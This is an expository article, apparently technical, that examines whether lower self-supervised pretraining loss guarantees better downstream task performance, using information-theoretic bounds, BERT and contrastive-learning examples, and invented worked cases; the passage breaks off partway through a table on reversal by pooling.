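# Does lower self-supervised pretraining loss predict better downstream performance?

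## Pretraining losses, encoders and heads: what is being asked

Self-supervised learning trains neural networks on unlabelled data. The training procedure hides or alters part of each example, such as a word in a sentence or a patch of a photograph, and the network has to recover or match it from the rest. This produces an encoder, a function f that turns an input X into a list of numbers, the representation Z = f(X). Engineers then put a small model, the head, on top of the encoder and train it with labels for the task they care about, such as predicting the sentiment of a review or the toxicity of a molecule.

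The first stage also produces, with almost no extra work, a pretraining loss, which measures how badly the network does at its self-supervised exercise, normally on data held out from training. Many practitioners assume that an encoder with a lower loss will also work better for the head. Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, call this the "conventional wisdom" for language models, where people use the loss both to follow a training run and to compare finished models, but they dispute it. The assumption is reasonable but far from obvious, because the first stage doesn't use the label.

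### The two stages in BERT

A concrete case helps. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *BERT*, trained a text encoder on 3.3 billion words of books and Wikipedia. Their procedure picks 15% of the tokens (words or pieces of words) in each passage at random. It replaces most of these with a mask symbol, swaps a tenth of them for random tokens and leaves another tenth alone. The encoder turns the damaged passage into one vector per position. An output layer then takes the vectors at the chosen positions and spreads probability over a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens. The loss at each position is −log p, where p is the probability that the layer gave to the original token. With logarithms to base 2, a probability of one half costs one bit and a probability of one in a thousand costs about ten. The original tokens are the training target, S. (BERT also learned to guess whether one sentence followed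 another in the source, an exercise that matters little here.)

The second stage discards that output layer. Suppose the task label, T, is whether a film review is positive or negative. BERT adds a special token at the start of every passage, and that token's final vector, which has 768 numbers in the smaller version of the model, represents the whole passage. The head is a matrix with one row per class, so for two classes it has 1,536 weights, compared with 110 million in the encoder.

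There are two usual ways to train the head. A linear probe freezes the encoder and trains only a linear head on Z. Fine-tuning trains the head and the encoder together on the labelled task, which is what Devlin and colleagues mostly did. *When Does Self-Supervised Learning Transfer to Time-Series Tasks?* (2026) describes a linear probe as measuring whether information about the task is linearly accessible in the frozen representation. A small nonlinear head on the same frozen encoder can also use information that is not linearly accessible. Fine-tuning results are harder to interpret because fine-tuning changes the encoder after its pretraining loss has been measured.

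The gap between fine-tuning an encoder and freezing it can be small. On a test of finding names in text, fine-tuning the smaller BERT gave an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall, out of 100) of 96.4. A recurrent network on top of the frozen encoder reached 96.1 when it received the last four layers and 94.9 when it received only the last. A report of an encoder's performance therefore needs to specify the head and the layers it reads from. BERT's design is still in use. *NeoMME* (2026) lists ModernBERT, EuroBERT and mmBERT, all from 2025, as updates of the same family.

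### The main families of loss

Masked-token prediction has a close relative in next-token prediction, where the model assigns a probability to each token given only the tokens before it. Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2025), in *Should We Still Pretrain Encoders with Masked Language Modeling?*, write the two losses side by side:

$$L_{\text{next}} = -\sum_{t} \log p(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1}), \qquad L_{\text{masked}} = -\sum_{i \in M} \log p(x_i \mid x_{\text{visible}})$$

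Here M is the set of masked positions. Both are log losses, measured in bits (or in nats, with natural logarithms), but they sum the losses on different predictions.

Contrastive learning trains an encoder to pick the correct match from a set of candidates, rather than the correct token from a vocabulary. The procedure makes two views of one example, such as two crops of a photograph, and mixes the second crop with crops of other photographs. The encoder has to give the true match a higher similarity score than the other candidates. The loss, usually called InfoNCE, is minus the log of the true match's share of the total exponentiated score. With N candidates, random guessing gives a loss of log N. *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding* (2018) proved that log N minus the optimal loss is a lower bound on the information that the two views share. This bound can never exceed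 log N, which is 8 bits for 256 candidates, and adding candidates raises the loss of an unchanged encoder. *A Mutual Information Maximization Perspective of Language Representation Learning* (2019) points out that InfoNCE is closely related to token prediction, because it is a cross-entropy that uses a sample of wrong answers instead of the full list.

Zbontar, Jing and colleagues (2021), in *Barlow Twins*, do without wrong answers. They pass two distorted copies of every image in a batch through the same network and compute a matrix C, whose entry C<sub>ij</sub> is the correlation, over the batch, between output unit i for the first copy and output unit j for the second. The loss pushes C towards the identity matrix:

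$$L = \sum_i (1 - C_{ii})^2 + \lambda \sum_i \sum_{j \neq i} C_{ij}^2$$

The first sum makes each unit respond alike to both copies. The second stops different units from repeating one another, which is why the method is labelled redundancy reduction. With the full loss, a linear probe reached 71.4% on ImageNet, a standard test of sorting photographs into a thousand classes. It reached 57.3% without the second sum and 0.1%, which is chance, without the first. Zbontar and colleagues compute the Barlow Twins loss on the output of a "projector", three extra layers that they discard after pretraining. The head receives the vector from before the projector, so the loss does not directly measure what the head uses.

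In the last family, the training target is itself the output of a network. In DINO, a self-distillation method described in *Data-Efficient Classifier Pretraining Through Diffusion Models* (2026), a student network learns to match the output of a teacher whose weights are a moving average of the student's own. A joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA, predicts the representation of one view from another; *V-JEPA 2* (2025) does this for hidden parts of a video. A network can solve these tasks trivially by returning the same output for every input, which makes its representation worthless. This is called collapse, and the usual defences are to block the gradient on the target side and to update the target network slowly.

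Because the target network changes during training, losses from two points in a run measure error on different prediction tasks. Balestriero and LeCun (2025), in *LeJEPA*, report that the losses of the latest JEPA models correlate poorly with downstream performance and may not fall steadily. They designed their own loss to fix this. To compare a surgical-video encoder with the general encoder it was trained from, *OmniRAS* (Borgioli, Getty and colleagues, 2026) scored each in its own representation space and corrected for chance. The surgical encoder predicted masked video better in 60 of 60 comparisons, but its lead on labelled tasks was smaller when the encoder was frozen than when its last blocks were fine-tuned.

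### Bits of uncertainty

For the log losses, a few definitions from information theory make "lower" precise. The entropy of S, H(S) = −Σ p(s) log₂ p(s), is the average uncertainty about S in bits. The conditional entropy, H(S|X), is the average uncertainty about S that remains once X is known. The mutual information, I(X;S) = H(S) − H(S|X), is the average number of bits by which knowing X reduces the uncertainty about S.

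Suppose a film review has one adjective masked, and the adjective is equally likely to be "superb", "lovely", "dull" or "awful". The entropy of the adjective, H(S), is then 2 bits. If the rest of the review, X, shows whether the adjective is positive or negative but not which of the two fitting adjectives the critic chose, then H(S|X) and I(X;S) are both 1 bit. No model, whatever its size, can average a loss below 1 bit when predicting the adjective.

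A model's loss is the cross-entropy, the average of −log₂ q, where q is the probability that its output layer gave to the right answer. This equals H(S|X) plus the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the true ones. The divergence is the excess loss, the part that better training could remove. Its size is usually unknown because nobody knows H(S|X) for natural text. Liu and colleagues could compute H(S|X) only because they generated their own text from models whose probabilities they had.

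An imperfect encoder might get the tone of the review right nine times in ten. Its representation Z leaves 1.47 bits of uncertainty about the adjective, and a well-calibrated output layer has a loss of exactly 1.47 bits. An overconfident layer that assigns 99% probability to the indicated tone has a loss of 1.68 bits for the same Z. The extra 0.21 bits come from the output layer, which the second stage discards. The table assumes good calibration. It also adds a second task, predicting whether the film is a comedy, and assumes that half of the films are comedies and that this is independent of tone and adjective.

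| What Z retains | Loss (bits) | I(Z;S) (bits) | Best accuracy, sentiment | Best accuracy, comedy or not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.00 | 0 | 50% | 50% |
| The tone, right nine times in ten | 1.47 | 0.53 | 90% | 50% |
| The tone exactly, and nothing else | 1.00 | 1.00 | 100% | 50% |

Each drop in loss comes with a better head for the sentiment task. The head for the comedy task does not improve as the loss falls to its minimum, even if the word "comedy" appears in the review's first line.

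The data processing inequality explains why no head can recover task information that is missing from Z. Anything computed from Z alone carries no more information about T than Z does, and Z carries no more than X, so I(Z;T) ≤ I(X;T). When the two sides are equal, *To Compress or Not to Compress* (Shwartz-Ziv and LeCun, 2023) calls the representation sufficient for the task. Fine-tuning gets around the limit on Z because it changes f and goes back to X, but it then has to learn the missing information from labelled data. The inequality gives only an upper bound on I(Z;T), which could be zero even at the lowest possible pretraining loss, so any guarantee about the task needs an extra assumption about how T relates to S.

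### Three claims under one sentence

The claim that lower loss means better transfer can be about (a) checkpoints from one training run, (b) different models trained on the same data with the same objective, or (c) models trained on different data or with different objectives. People often support one of these claims with evidence for another.

Claim (a) is about checkpoints, the states of a model saved at different points in training, so the architecture, data and objective stay the same. It matters for deciding when to stop training and which checkpoint to keep. In *How Well Do Large-Scale Chemical Language Models Transfer to Downstream Tasks?*, Sagawa and Kojima (2026) describe the loss as a common criterion for both decisions in chemistry. They varied model size, data size and training time separately. That design is worth copying because, in their molecule models, larger encoders tended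 to transfer better, while longer training kept lowering the loss after the downstream scores had peaked.

Claim (b) matters for deciding how to use compute, for example on a larger model or on a longer run of a small one. Devlin and colleagues provided some of the first evidence for it by training six BERT models of different sizes and reporting their perplexity on masked tokens, which expresses the loss as an effective number of equally likely choices. Across the models, perplexity fell from 5.84 to 3.23 (about 2.55 to 1.69 bits per token), while accuracy on MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows logically from another, rose from 77.9% to 86.6%. The ranking by perplexity matched the ranking by accuracy on all three tasks in the comparison. But the models differed in size as well as loss, so we can't tell from these six which of the two improved accuracy.

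*Compressing BERT* (Gordon, Duh and Andrews, 2020) reports a more suggestive result from deliberately damaging the encoder. Gordon and colleagues deleted between 10% and 90% of BERT's weights, smallest first, continued pretraining to let the model recover, and fine-tuned each version on five language tasks. Between the intact model and the most damaged one, pretraining loss rose from 1.82 to 5.83 and average accuracy fell from 87.2% to 73.4%. In a variant where the deleted weights could grow back during fine-tuning, accuracy on each task fell along a nearly straight line as the loss rose, with slopes that differed considerably between tasks. Deleting a further 30% of the weights lowered accuracy by about one point at spotting duplicate questions and ten at judging grammaticality. Gordon and colleagues took the slope to measure "how much a bit of BERT is worth to each task".

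This relationship was observed without a theory to explain it, and the linear trend depends heavily on badly damaged encoders. Up to 60% deletion, the loss rose only from 1.82 to 2.25 and average accuracy changed by 1.6 points. Even within that range, higher loss did not always mean lower accuracy. Between 50% and 60% deletion, the loss rose, but accuracy on a sentiment task also rose, from 90.9% to 91.4%. The trend is therefore little help to an engineer choosing between two working encoders whose losses differ by a few hundredths.

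Claim (c) is the boldest, because the two losses may not be on the same scale. Masking more of the input raises the loss regardless of the encoder's quality, because there is less to predict from. *Towards Early Prediction of Self-Supervised Speech Model Performance* (2025) argues that, for speech, a larger mask can produce both a higher loss and a better starting point for downstream tasks. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues compared masked with next-token training across 38 text encoders, which they judged by fine-tuned scores. Masked training was generally better, though next-token training was ahead early on, and no masking ratio was best for every task and model size.

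That comparison took 15,120 fine-tuning runs and about 9,000 of the project's 110,000 GPU hours. This amount of compute was manageable, but labels may be scarcer. Balestriero and LeCun object that monitoring a labelled task during pretraining is resource-intensive and ties the choice of encoder to that one task. If pretraining loss reliably tracked transfer performance, a laboratory could choose its training settings before labelling any data.

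## From a lower loss to a guarantee about the task

Choosing settings this way is safe only if a low pretraining loss guarantees something about performance on a task that was not part of pretraining. *Error Analysis of Deep Learning* (2026) notes that results about a pretraining objective give such a guarantee only if that objective is also linked to the error on the task.

The usual argument that a lower loss leads to better task performance relies on mutual information. A low loss implies that the representation Z holds much of the available information about the training target, S. If S carries most of what the input reveals about the task label, T, then Z must hold information about T too. Both steps have been proved, but together they don't guarantee that Z holds any information about T until the loss is very close to its minimum.

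### From the loss to information about the target

For a log loss such as BERT's, let q(S|Z) be the probability that the output layer gives to the right answer, and let p(S|Z) be the true distribution of the target among inputs that share the same representation. Then

$$L = H(S|Z) + \mathbb{E}_Z\left[\mathrm{KL}\big(p(S|Z)\,\|\,q(S|Z)\big)\right]$$

The first term is the uncertainty about S that Z leaves. The second is the output layer's own error, a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is never negative. The loss is therefore at least H(S|Z), and subtracting both from H(S) gives

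$$I(Z;S) = H(S) - H(S|Z) \;\geq\; H(S) - L$$

*On Variational Bounds of Mutual Information* (Poole, Ozair and colleagues, 2019) traces this inequality to a 2003 paper by Barber and Agakov. The inequality holds for any output layer, however poor, and becomes an equality when q equals p.

The same algebra shows what the excess loss consists of:

$$L - H(S|X) = I(X;S|Z) + \mathbb{E}_Z\left[\mathrm{KL}\big(p(S|Z)\,\|\,q(S|Z)\big)\right]$$

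Here the conditional mutual information I(X;S|Z) is the number of bits about the target S that the input X holds and the representation Z lacks. In the film-review example with the overconfident output layer, the excess was 0.68 bits, 0.47 from the encoder and 0.21 from the output layer. Only the encoder's share affects the head, but the loss includes both. An encoder with a slightly lower loss than another may therefore hold less information about S, if its output layer is better calibrated.

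H(S) is usually unknown for natural data, so nobody can convert a loss of 1.7 bits into a value for I(Z;S). Poole and colleagues point out that we can still compare encoders that predict the same target, because H(S) is the same for all of them. If one encoder's loss is 0.1 bits lower than another's, its lower bound on I(Z;S) is 0.1 bits higher.

### Contrastive losses and their ceiling

InfoNCE is also a log loss, but what the network predicts is the position of the true match in a list of N candidates. If every position is equally likely, its entropy is log N. By the inequality above, log N − L is then at most the information that Z and the candidates together give about the position. The only clue to the position is the statistical dependence between Z and its true match, so this information can't exceed I(Z;S). Hence

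$$I(Z;S) \;\geq\; \log N - L_{\text{InfoNCE}}$$

This argument requires the wrong candidates to be independent draws. The 2018 derivation of the bound used an approximation, and Poole and colleagues gave the first proof without one.

The loss can't fall below zero, so the bound can't rise above log N. McAllester and Stratos (2018), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, measured the effect of this ceiling on pairs of 128-dimensional Gaussian vectors, for which a formula gives the true mutual information. Each training step used 128 pairs, so the ceiling was ln 128, or 4.85 nats (a nat is 1.44 bits). They compared InfoNCE and several other estimators with their own, the difference of entropies. It fits one model to predict a vector without using its partner and another to predict the same vector from its partner, then subtracts the second model's loss from the first's.

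| True mutual information (nats) | InfoNCE estimate | Difference of entropies |
|---|---|---|
| 4.13 | 2.73 | 4.19 |
| 18.41 | 4.82 | 18.38 |
| 106.29 | 4.85 | 104.18 |

McAllester and Stratos tuned every estimator to come as close as possible to the known answer, so these estimates are best cases. Between the second row and the third, the true information grows almost sixfold, but the InfoNCE estimate changes by only 0.03 nats. A contrastive loss this close to its ceiling is nearly useless for ranking encoders by how much information they hold about the target. The ceiling rises only with the logarithm of the number of candidates, so a batch would need about 10<sup>46</sup> candidates to reach 106 nats.

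### Why nobody can certify large amounts of information

McAllester and Stratos proved that no estimator can remove the ceiling if its guarantee must hold for every possible distribution. Suppose a method takes n samples and, for any distribution, returns a valid lower bound on the mutual information with 99% confidence. If n is at least 50, that bound will be no larger than 2 ln n + 5 nats, with probability at least 96%. A million samples can therefore certify at most about 33 nats, or 47 bits.

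The proof relies on the fact that it is hard to show that a variable has high entropy. If n values are drawn at random from a list much longer than n², they will probably include no repeats, and they will look the same whether the list is finite or endless. No method can then rule out the finite list, so none can certify more entropy than that list has. Mutual information between two variables is never larger than the entropy of either, so the same limit applies to it.

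The difficulty in estimating H(S) − L comes from H(S). The loss L is easier to measure because, with a cap on the worst possible score, it is an average of bounded numbers, and the error of a sample average shrinks as 1/√n. The difference-of-entropies estimator avoids the ceiling by giving up the guarantee. On real text, it gave plausible values of 120 bits for pairs of related news articles and 55 bits for English sentences with their German translations. For randomly shuffled pairs, it gave −2.4 and −2.6 bits, although true mutual information is never negative.

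McAllester and Stratos also found an error in the proof that MINE, a popular neural estimator, needs only a moderate number of samples. The proof used a standard inequality for averages of bounded variables but applied it to the exponential of the variable, which has a far larger range.

A more accurate estimate of mutual information may not produce a better encoder. Ryu, Yeddanapudi and Xu (2025), in *Contrastive Predictive Coding Done Right for Mutual Information Estimation*, argue that InfoNCE is not a valid estimator. They corrected it by adding an "anchor" class, which removed much of the bias. The corrected loss gave the most accurate estimates in their tests, but encoders trained with it did no better on downstream tasks. They conclude that contrastive learning is useful because the network learns structured density ratios (how much more likely two views are to occur together than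 by chance), not because it estimates mutual information accurately.

### Losses without a direct reading in bits

Squared error on a fixed target can still count as a log loss, if the output layer's prediction is treated as the centre of a Gaussian distribution. With d pixel values and an average squared error of D per value, the bound becomes

$$I(Z;S) \;\geq\; h(S) - \tfrac{d}{2}\log_2(2\pi e D)$$

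where h(S) is the entropy of a continuous variable. This is valid but probably very loose for images, because real prediction errors are neither Gaussian nor independent from pixel to pixel.

The harder cases are the losses whose target is the output of a network. *Spectral Ghost in Representation Learning* (2026) contrasts masked autoencoders, which regress onto fixed pixels, with JEPA models and the related method SimSiam, which regress onto a "bootstrapped" target in representation space. The entropy of such a target is no longer a constant, since training can lower the loss by making the target easier to predict. *JEDI* (2026) makes this explicit for a probabilistic version of JEPA. For two views X₁ and X₂ with representations Z₁ and Z₂, its identity rearranges to

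$$L_{\text{JEPA}} = \hat I(X_1;Z_1) + \hat I(X_2;Z_2) - I(X_1;X_2) + r$$

where the hats mark variational versions of the information terms and r collects two further terms. With everything else fixed, the loss falls when the representations keep less of their inputs. Collapse, where they keep nothing, is the extreme case.

Sabby, Sui and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Supervised Representation Learning as Mutual Information Maximization*, try to give these losses a reading in terms of information after all. They start from the Donsker–Varadhan bound, which holds for any function g that scores a pair of representations:

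$$I(Z_1;Z_2) \;\geq\; \mathbb{E}_{\text{matched}}\left[g(Z_1,Z_2)\right] - \ln \mathbb{E}_{\text{unmatched}}\left[e^{g(Z_1,Z_2)}\right]$$

The first term is the average score of two views of the same example, and the second grows when views of different examples also score highly. A collapsed encoder gives every pair the same score, so the two terms cancel and the bound is correctly zero.

SimSiam and a similar method, BYOL, train one branch of a network to match the output of another branch that receives no gradient. Their losses contain only the first term, with cosine similarity as the score. Sabby and colleagues propose that the predictor, a small extra network on the trained branch, makes up for the missing second term. They support this with an experiment on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, in which SimSiam collapsed without its predictor. When they replaced its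 loss with the full two-term bound, it reached 88.4% linear-probe accuracy without a predictor, compared with 89.7% for ordinary SimSiam.

For Barlow Twins they offer a derivation. They replace the logarithm with the mean plus the variance of the unmatched scores, which is a truncated Taylor series, and take the dot product of the two outputs as the score. Batch normalisation makes the mean roughly zero. The variance is then close to a constant plus the sum of the squared off-diagonal entries of the correlation matrix C, which leaves

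$$L \approx -\sum_i C_{ii} + \sum_{i \neq j} C_{ij}^2$$

This closely resembles the Barlow Twins loss, but it isn't a bound, because a truncated series can be larger or smaller than the original. Sabby and colleagues checked the variance step on simulated Gaussian outputs and found errors of at most 0.8%, but this check doesn't cover the truncation. The original logarithm is infinite for unbounded Gaussian outputs, so the derivation depends on their assumption that scores are bounded.

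Measurements by Sabby and colleagues also weaken the case for using information between views to predict transfer. On CIFAR-10, estimated information between views rose during training for every method they tested. Yet their stripped-down self-distillation method, which had the highest estimates in its family under three estimators, scored 88.6% with a linear probe, while BYOL scored 91.3%. On the larger ImageNet100, it scored 70.7% and BYOL scored 81.1%, although the stripped-down method used a smaller batch there. On TinyImageNet, it was slightly ahead of BYOL. The estimates are crude. One of the three bounds, for example, can never exceed 2 nats, because a cosine score lies between −1 and 1. The researchers read the estimates only as trends, and they add that two encoders can have the same information between views while retaining different parts of the input. The same possibility limits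 the argument for log losses, even though its first step is sound for those losses.

### The redundancy assumption

Information about S is useful only to the extent that S has something to do with the task. Tsai, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Self-supervised Learning from a Multi-view Perspective*, turn this into an assumption. They treat the input and the training target as two views of the same data and assume that

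$$I(X;T|S) \leq \epsilon$$

for some small ε. The left-hand side is the redundancy gap, the number of bits about the label that someone who already knew S could still learn from X. For the film reviews with a hidden adjective, the gap is zero when the label is the sentiment, because the adjective reveals the tone. It is a full bit when the label is whether the film is a comedy.

Tsai and colleagues consider the assumption mild for augmented photographs, where cropping or recolouring changes an image's style but not its content. They note that it can fail when heavy noise hides the object entirely. It could also fail if BERT's procedure masked too many words, because the hidden and visible parts of a passage could then hold different information about the task.

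Their Theorem 1 concerns an encoder that maximises I(Z;S), which means that Z holds everything the input reveals about the target. For such an encoder,

$$I(X;T) \;\geq\; I(Z;T) \;\geq\; I(X;T) - \epsilon$$

so pretraining loses at most ε bits of information about the label, without having seen a single label. Theorem 2 describes what else such an encoder has to keep. Any Z that maximises I(Z;S) contains at least I(X;S|T) bits with no bearing on the task, because the two views share those bits and the loss makes no distinction between them and the useful ones.

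Testing these theorems directly would require measuring conditional information, which Tsai and colleagues regard as even harder than measuring mutual information. They measured accuracy instead, in one setting where the assumption holds and one where it may not. The first used Omniglot, a collection of handwritten characters, with another drawing of the same character as the training target. Either drawing determines the label, so the redundancy gap is zero, but pairing the drawings requires knowing which character each one shows, which an unlabelled dataset wouldn't provide. The second used photographs with their captions as the target, where the gap may be large. A large gap removes the guarantee but doesn't rule out good transfer, and training on the captions did improve a pretrained image encoder.

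### Extending the theorem to imperfect encoders

No real encoder maximises I(Z;S), so Theorem 1 doesn't apply directly to any of the models that an engineer might compare. A short derivation extends it. Assume that Z is a function of X, so that the encoder has no access to S or T except through its input. (Random noise inside the encoder is harmless if it is independent of both.) The label information that the encoder loses is then I(X;T) − I(Z;T) = I(X;T|Z), and the chain rule for mutual information gives

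$$I(X;T|Z) \;\leq\; I(X;S,T|Z) \;=\; I(X;S|Z) + I(X;T|S,Z)$$

The inequality holds because X can't be less informative about S and T together than about T alone. The last term, I(X;T|S,Z), is at most the redundancy gap I(X;T|S), because Z is a function of X and knowing it can only reduce what X still has to add. The other term, I(X;S|Z), is the encoder's share of the excess loss, so it is at most L − H(S|X). Putting these together,

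$$I(Z;T) \;\geq\; I(X;T) \;-\; I(X;T|S) \;-\; \big(L - H(S|X)\big)$$

The representation holds at least as much information about the label as the input does, minus the redundancy gap and the excess loss. When the excess loss is zero, this reduces to Theorem 1.

Tsai and colleagues prove a similar bound in their appendix: for any encoder, I(Z;T) is at least I(Z;S) − I(X;S|T) − I(Z;X|S,T). With a perfectly calibrated output layer, their bound differs from the excess-loss bound only by subtracting I(Z;X|S,T), which the chain rule makes unnecessary.

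There is a more practical way to write the result. The lowest log loss that any head can reach on the label is H(T|Z), and

$$H(T|Z) \;\leq\; H(T|X) + I(X;T|S) + \big(L - H(S|X)\big)$$

Each bit of excess pretraining loss can therefore raise the best possible head's log loss on the task by up to one bit. For a label with two classes, this log loss also bounds the error rate. If the best guess is wrong with probability p for some value of Z, at least 2p bits of uncertainty about the label remain at that value, so the average error rate is at most half of H(T|Z). When the redundancy gap is zero and the input fully determines the label, the error rate is at most 5% for an excess loss of 0.1 bits and at most 50%, which is chance, for an excess loss of one bit. Theorem 4 of Tsai and colleagues also converts information into error, but it is too loose to help with two classes because its cap is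 50% even when the redundancy gap and the supervised error are both zero.

The excess-loss bound can also take a form that doesn't involve H(S|X):

$$I(Z;T) \;\geq\; \big(H(S) - L\big) - I(X;S|T)$$

The term subtracted at the end is the information the two views share apart from the task. It is zero for sentiment in the film-review example, because once the tone is known, the rest of the review gives no further clue to the adjective. Every bit by which the loss falls below H(S) is then a bit of information about sentiment, which is why the sentiment head improved steadily as the loss fell. *Predicting What You Already Know Helps* (2020) bases its main results on a similar assumption, that the views are nearly independent once the label is known, and extends them to imperfect pretraining with a squared loss. Tsai and colleagues cite earlier work that judged the assumption too strong to hold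 in practice. For example, two crops of a photograph of a dog share the dog's colour, the lighting and the grass as well as the label "dog".

Lin and Mei (2025), in *A Statistical Theory of Contrastive Learning via Approximate Sufficient Statistics*, provide a published guarantee for imperfect contrastive encoders. They call the information that an encoder loses about the second view its "sufficiency", which is a slightly confusing name since lower is better, and show that it is at most the excess contrastive loss when the number of candidates is large. For a task with a numerical answer, some head then exists whose mean squared error satisfies

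$$\text{error} \;\leq\; c\left(B^2\sqrt{\text{information lost}} + \epsilon_{\text{aug}}\right)$$

Here c is a constant, B limits the size of the answer, and ε<sub>aug</sub> is the average squared change in the correct answer when the augmentation alters the input. ε<sub>aug</sub> takes the place of the redundancy gap. For example, a random crop that removes the object changes the correct answer, and no amount of pretraining makes up for that. Because of the square root, reducing the lost information a hundredfold reduces its term only tenfold. Lin and Mei prove a similar result for classification.

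Lin and Mei also bound the loss of information, with an error term that shrinks as the total number of training pairs grows and doesn't depend on the batch size. This is consistent with McAllester and Stratos's theorem because Lin and Mei assume a limit on how much more likely two views are to occur together than by chance, and that limit also caps the mutual information.

Two conditions in this work also apply to the excess-loss bound. The head can be any function, which allows far more than a linear probe does. The guarantee is for augmented inputs, and Lin and Mei can extend it to the original inputs only when augmentation leaves the overall distribution of inputs unchanged. Masking text changes that distribution, since the mask symbol never occurs in an ordinary film review.

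### Nine bits and four encoders

An invented example shows how little the bound may constrain an encoder. Suppose each record consists of nine independent, fair bits. One is the label, and the other eight are nuisance bits that have no bearing on the task. The input and the training target are two views that both contain all nine bits. Then H(S) is 9 bits, H(S|X) is zero, and the input holds 1 bit about the label. The redundancy gap is zero, so Tsai and colleagues' assumption holds perfectly. The table compares four encoders with calibrated output layers.

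| Encoder | What Z keeps | Loss (bits) | Lower bound on I(Z;T) | Actual I(Z;T) | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 nuisance bits | 1 | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| B | The label and 7 nuisance bits | 1 | 0 | 1 | 100% |
| C | The label and 4 nuisance bits | 4 | −3 | 1 | 100% |
| D | 8 nuisance bits, and the label in half of all records | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 75% |

Encoder D keeps the label only when the first nuisance bit is 1.

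A and B have the same loss, but B's head is always right, while A's is no better than chance. C's loss is four times A's, but its representation is as good for this task as the original data. All four satisfy the bound. For C the bound is −3 bits, which has no effect because information can't be negative.

The guarantee holds only when the excess loss is less than the information in the label, which is 1 bit here. With a larger excess loss, the encoder could have discarded the label entirely. The alternative form of the bound gives the same threshold. The views share 8 bits irrelevant to the task, so Z must hold more than 8 bits about S before any of them has to concern the label.

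Even past the threshold, a lower loss doesn't guarantee a better representation. From B to D, the loss halves and the lower bound rises from 0 to 0.5 bits, but the actual information about the label falls from 1 bit to 0.5 and the best accuracy from 100% to 75%. A rising lower bound forces the true value up only if the true value would otherwise be below it, as A's would be.

This is a worst case, and the loss may still be a good predictor on average. Suppose that encoders learn the nine bits in random order. An encoder that has learned k of them then has the label with probability k/9, so across many encoders, average head performance improves linearly as the loss falls. For any particular pair, the encoder with the lower loss still isn't guaranteed to have the better head. Whether practice is closer to the worst case or to this random-order case depends on the order in which real encoders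 learn information, which the inequalities don't determine.

### How far real encoders are from the threshold

In a passage of 500 tokens, BERT's pretraining procedure selects about 75 for prediction. The losses of Devlin and colleagues' six models ranged from 2.55 to 1.69 bits per selected token, a difference of roughly 65 bits over the passage. The sentiment of the passage carries at most one bit of information, so the bound guarantees nothing about it unless the excess loss is below about 0.013 bits per selected token. BERT also predicts each masked token separately, so it can't represent the dependence between two masked words such as "New" and "York", and part of the excess would remain even with a perfect encoder.

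The guarantee also depends on which vector the head receives. In Barlow Twins, the head receives the vector before the projector. A lower bound on the information in the projector's output also holds for that vector, because the projector can't add information. In BERT, the bound applies to the vectors at the selected positions taken together, but it gives no lower bound for the special token's vector, which the sentiment head receives.

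We also cannot confirm from samples alone that an encoder trained on natural data has crossed the threshold. To put an upper limit on the excess loss, we need a lower limit on H(S|X), the uncertainty that no model could remove. But long passages rarely occur twice in a corpus, and a sample without repeats is consistent with H(S|X) being zero, meaning that every passage fully determines its missing words. McAllester and Stratos conclude more generally that, without assumptions about the data, no one can rule out a future model with a much lower cross-entropy loss.

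## Which quantities must stay fixed in a fair test

Since nobody knows H(S|X) for natural data, a fair comparison between encoders has to make it cancel out. Grouping the terms of the excess-loss bound shows when it does:

$$I(Z;T) \;\geq\; C - L, \qquad C = I(X;T) - I(X;T|S) + H(S|X)$$

C depends on the data and the pretraining task, not on the encoder. If two encoders share C, the one with the lower loss has the better guarantee. Otherwise, the encoder with the higher loss has the better guarantee whenever its C exceeds the other's by more than the difference in loss.

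### What changes the constants

The table treats H(S) and H(S|X) together as the target entropies.

| Change | Target entropies | I(X;T) | Redundancy gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A different corpus | Change | Changes | Changes |
| A different tokeniser | Change per token | Same, if no text is lost | Can change under masking |
| More masking | Rise | Falls or stays the same | Narrows or stays the same |
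| Stronger augmentation | Usually rise | Falls or stays the same | Can go either way |
| A different downstream task | Same | Changes | Changes |

Changing the pretraining corpus can change both the loss and downstream performance. The bound also assumes that the task's inputs come from the same distribution as the data used to compute L, so a low loss on web pages doesn't guarantee good performance on hospital notes. Changing the downstream task leaves every encoder's loss, and therefore the ranking by loss, the same, but it can change which encoder performs best.

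The entries for masking are less obvious. In BERT's procedure, the visible words X and the hidden words S together make up the passage W. The redundancy gap is then I(W;T) − I(S;T), and hiding more words can only make S more informative. The harm from heavy masking that Tsai and colleagues warn about occurs because masking removes words from the input, which lowers I(X;T). More masking therefore raises two of the terms in C and lowers the third, and we can't tell from the loss which effect is larger.

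### Settings that rescale the loss

Other settings change the loss even when the encoder and the data stay the same. Suppose a contrastive encoder gives the true match a cosine similarity 0.5 higher than that of every wrong candidate. InfoNCE usually divides similarities by a temperature, τ, before exponentiating them, so with N candidates the loss is

$$L = \log_2\left(1 + (N-1)\,e^{-0.5/\tau}\right)$$

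The same encoder can have a contrastive loss of 1.44 bits with 256 candidates and a temperature of 0.1, 4.84 bits with 4,096 candidates at that temperature, and 6.57 bits with 256 candidates and a temperature of 0.5. The downstream head would receive the same representation in all three cases. Subtracting each loss from log₂ N, where N is the number of candidates, doesn't remove the differences, because the results are 6.56, 7.16 and 1.43 bits.

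The Barlow Twins loss depends on the width of the projector, because its second sum has one term for every pair of different output units. Widening the projector from 2,048 to 8,192 units multiplies the number of terms by 16, and the sum too if the average squared correlation stays the same. Squared-error losses depend on the scale of the pixel values, so storing them as 0 to 255 rather than 0 to 1 multiplies the loss by about 65,000. Normalising each image patch to zero mean and unit variance changes more than the scale, because it removes the patch's brightness and contrast from the training target.

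### Reversal by pooling

Mixing encoders that differ in something the test should hold fixed, such as the pretraining dataset, can reverse the apparent link between loss and performance. In an example with invented numbers, three encoders are pretrained on dataset A and three on dataset B, and all six are tested on the same downstream task. A negative correlation means that lower loss goes with higher accuracy.

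| Encoders | Losses | Accuracies (%) | Pearson correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset A | 2.0, 1.8, 1.6 | 60, 64, 68 | −1 |
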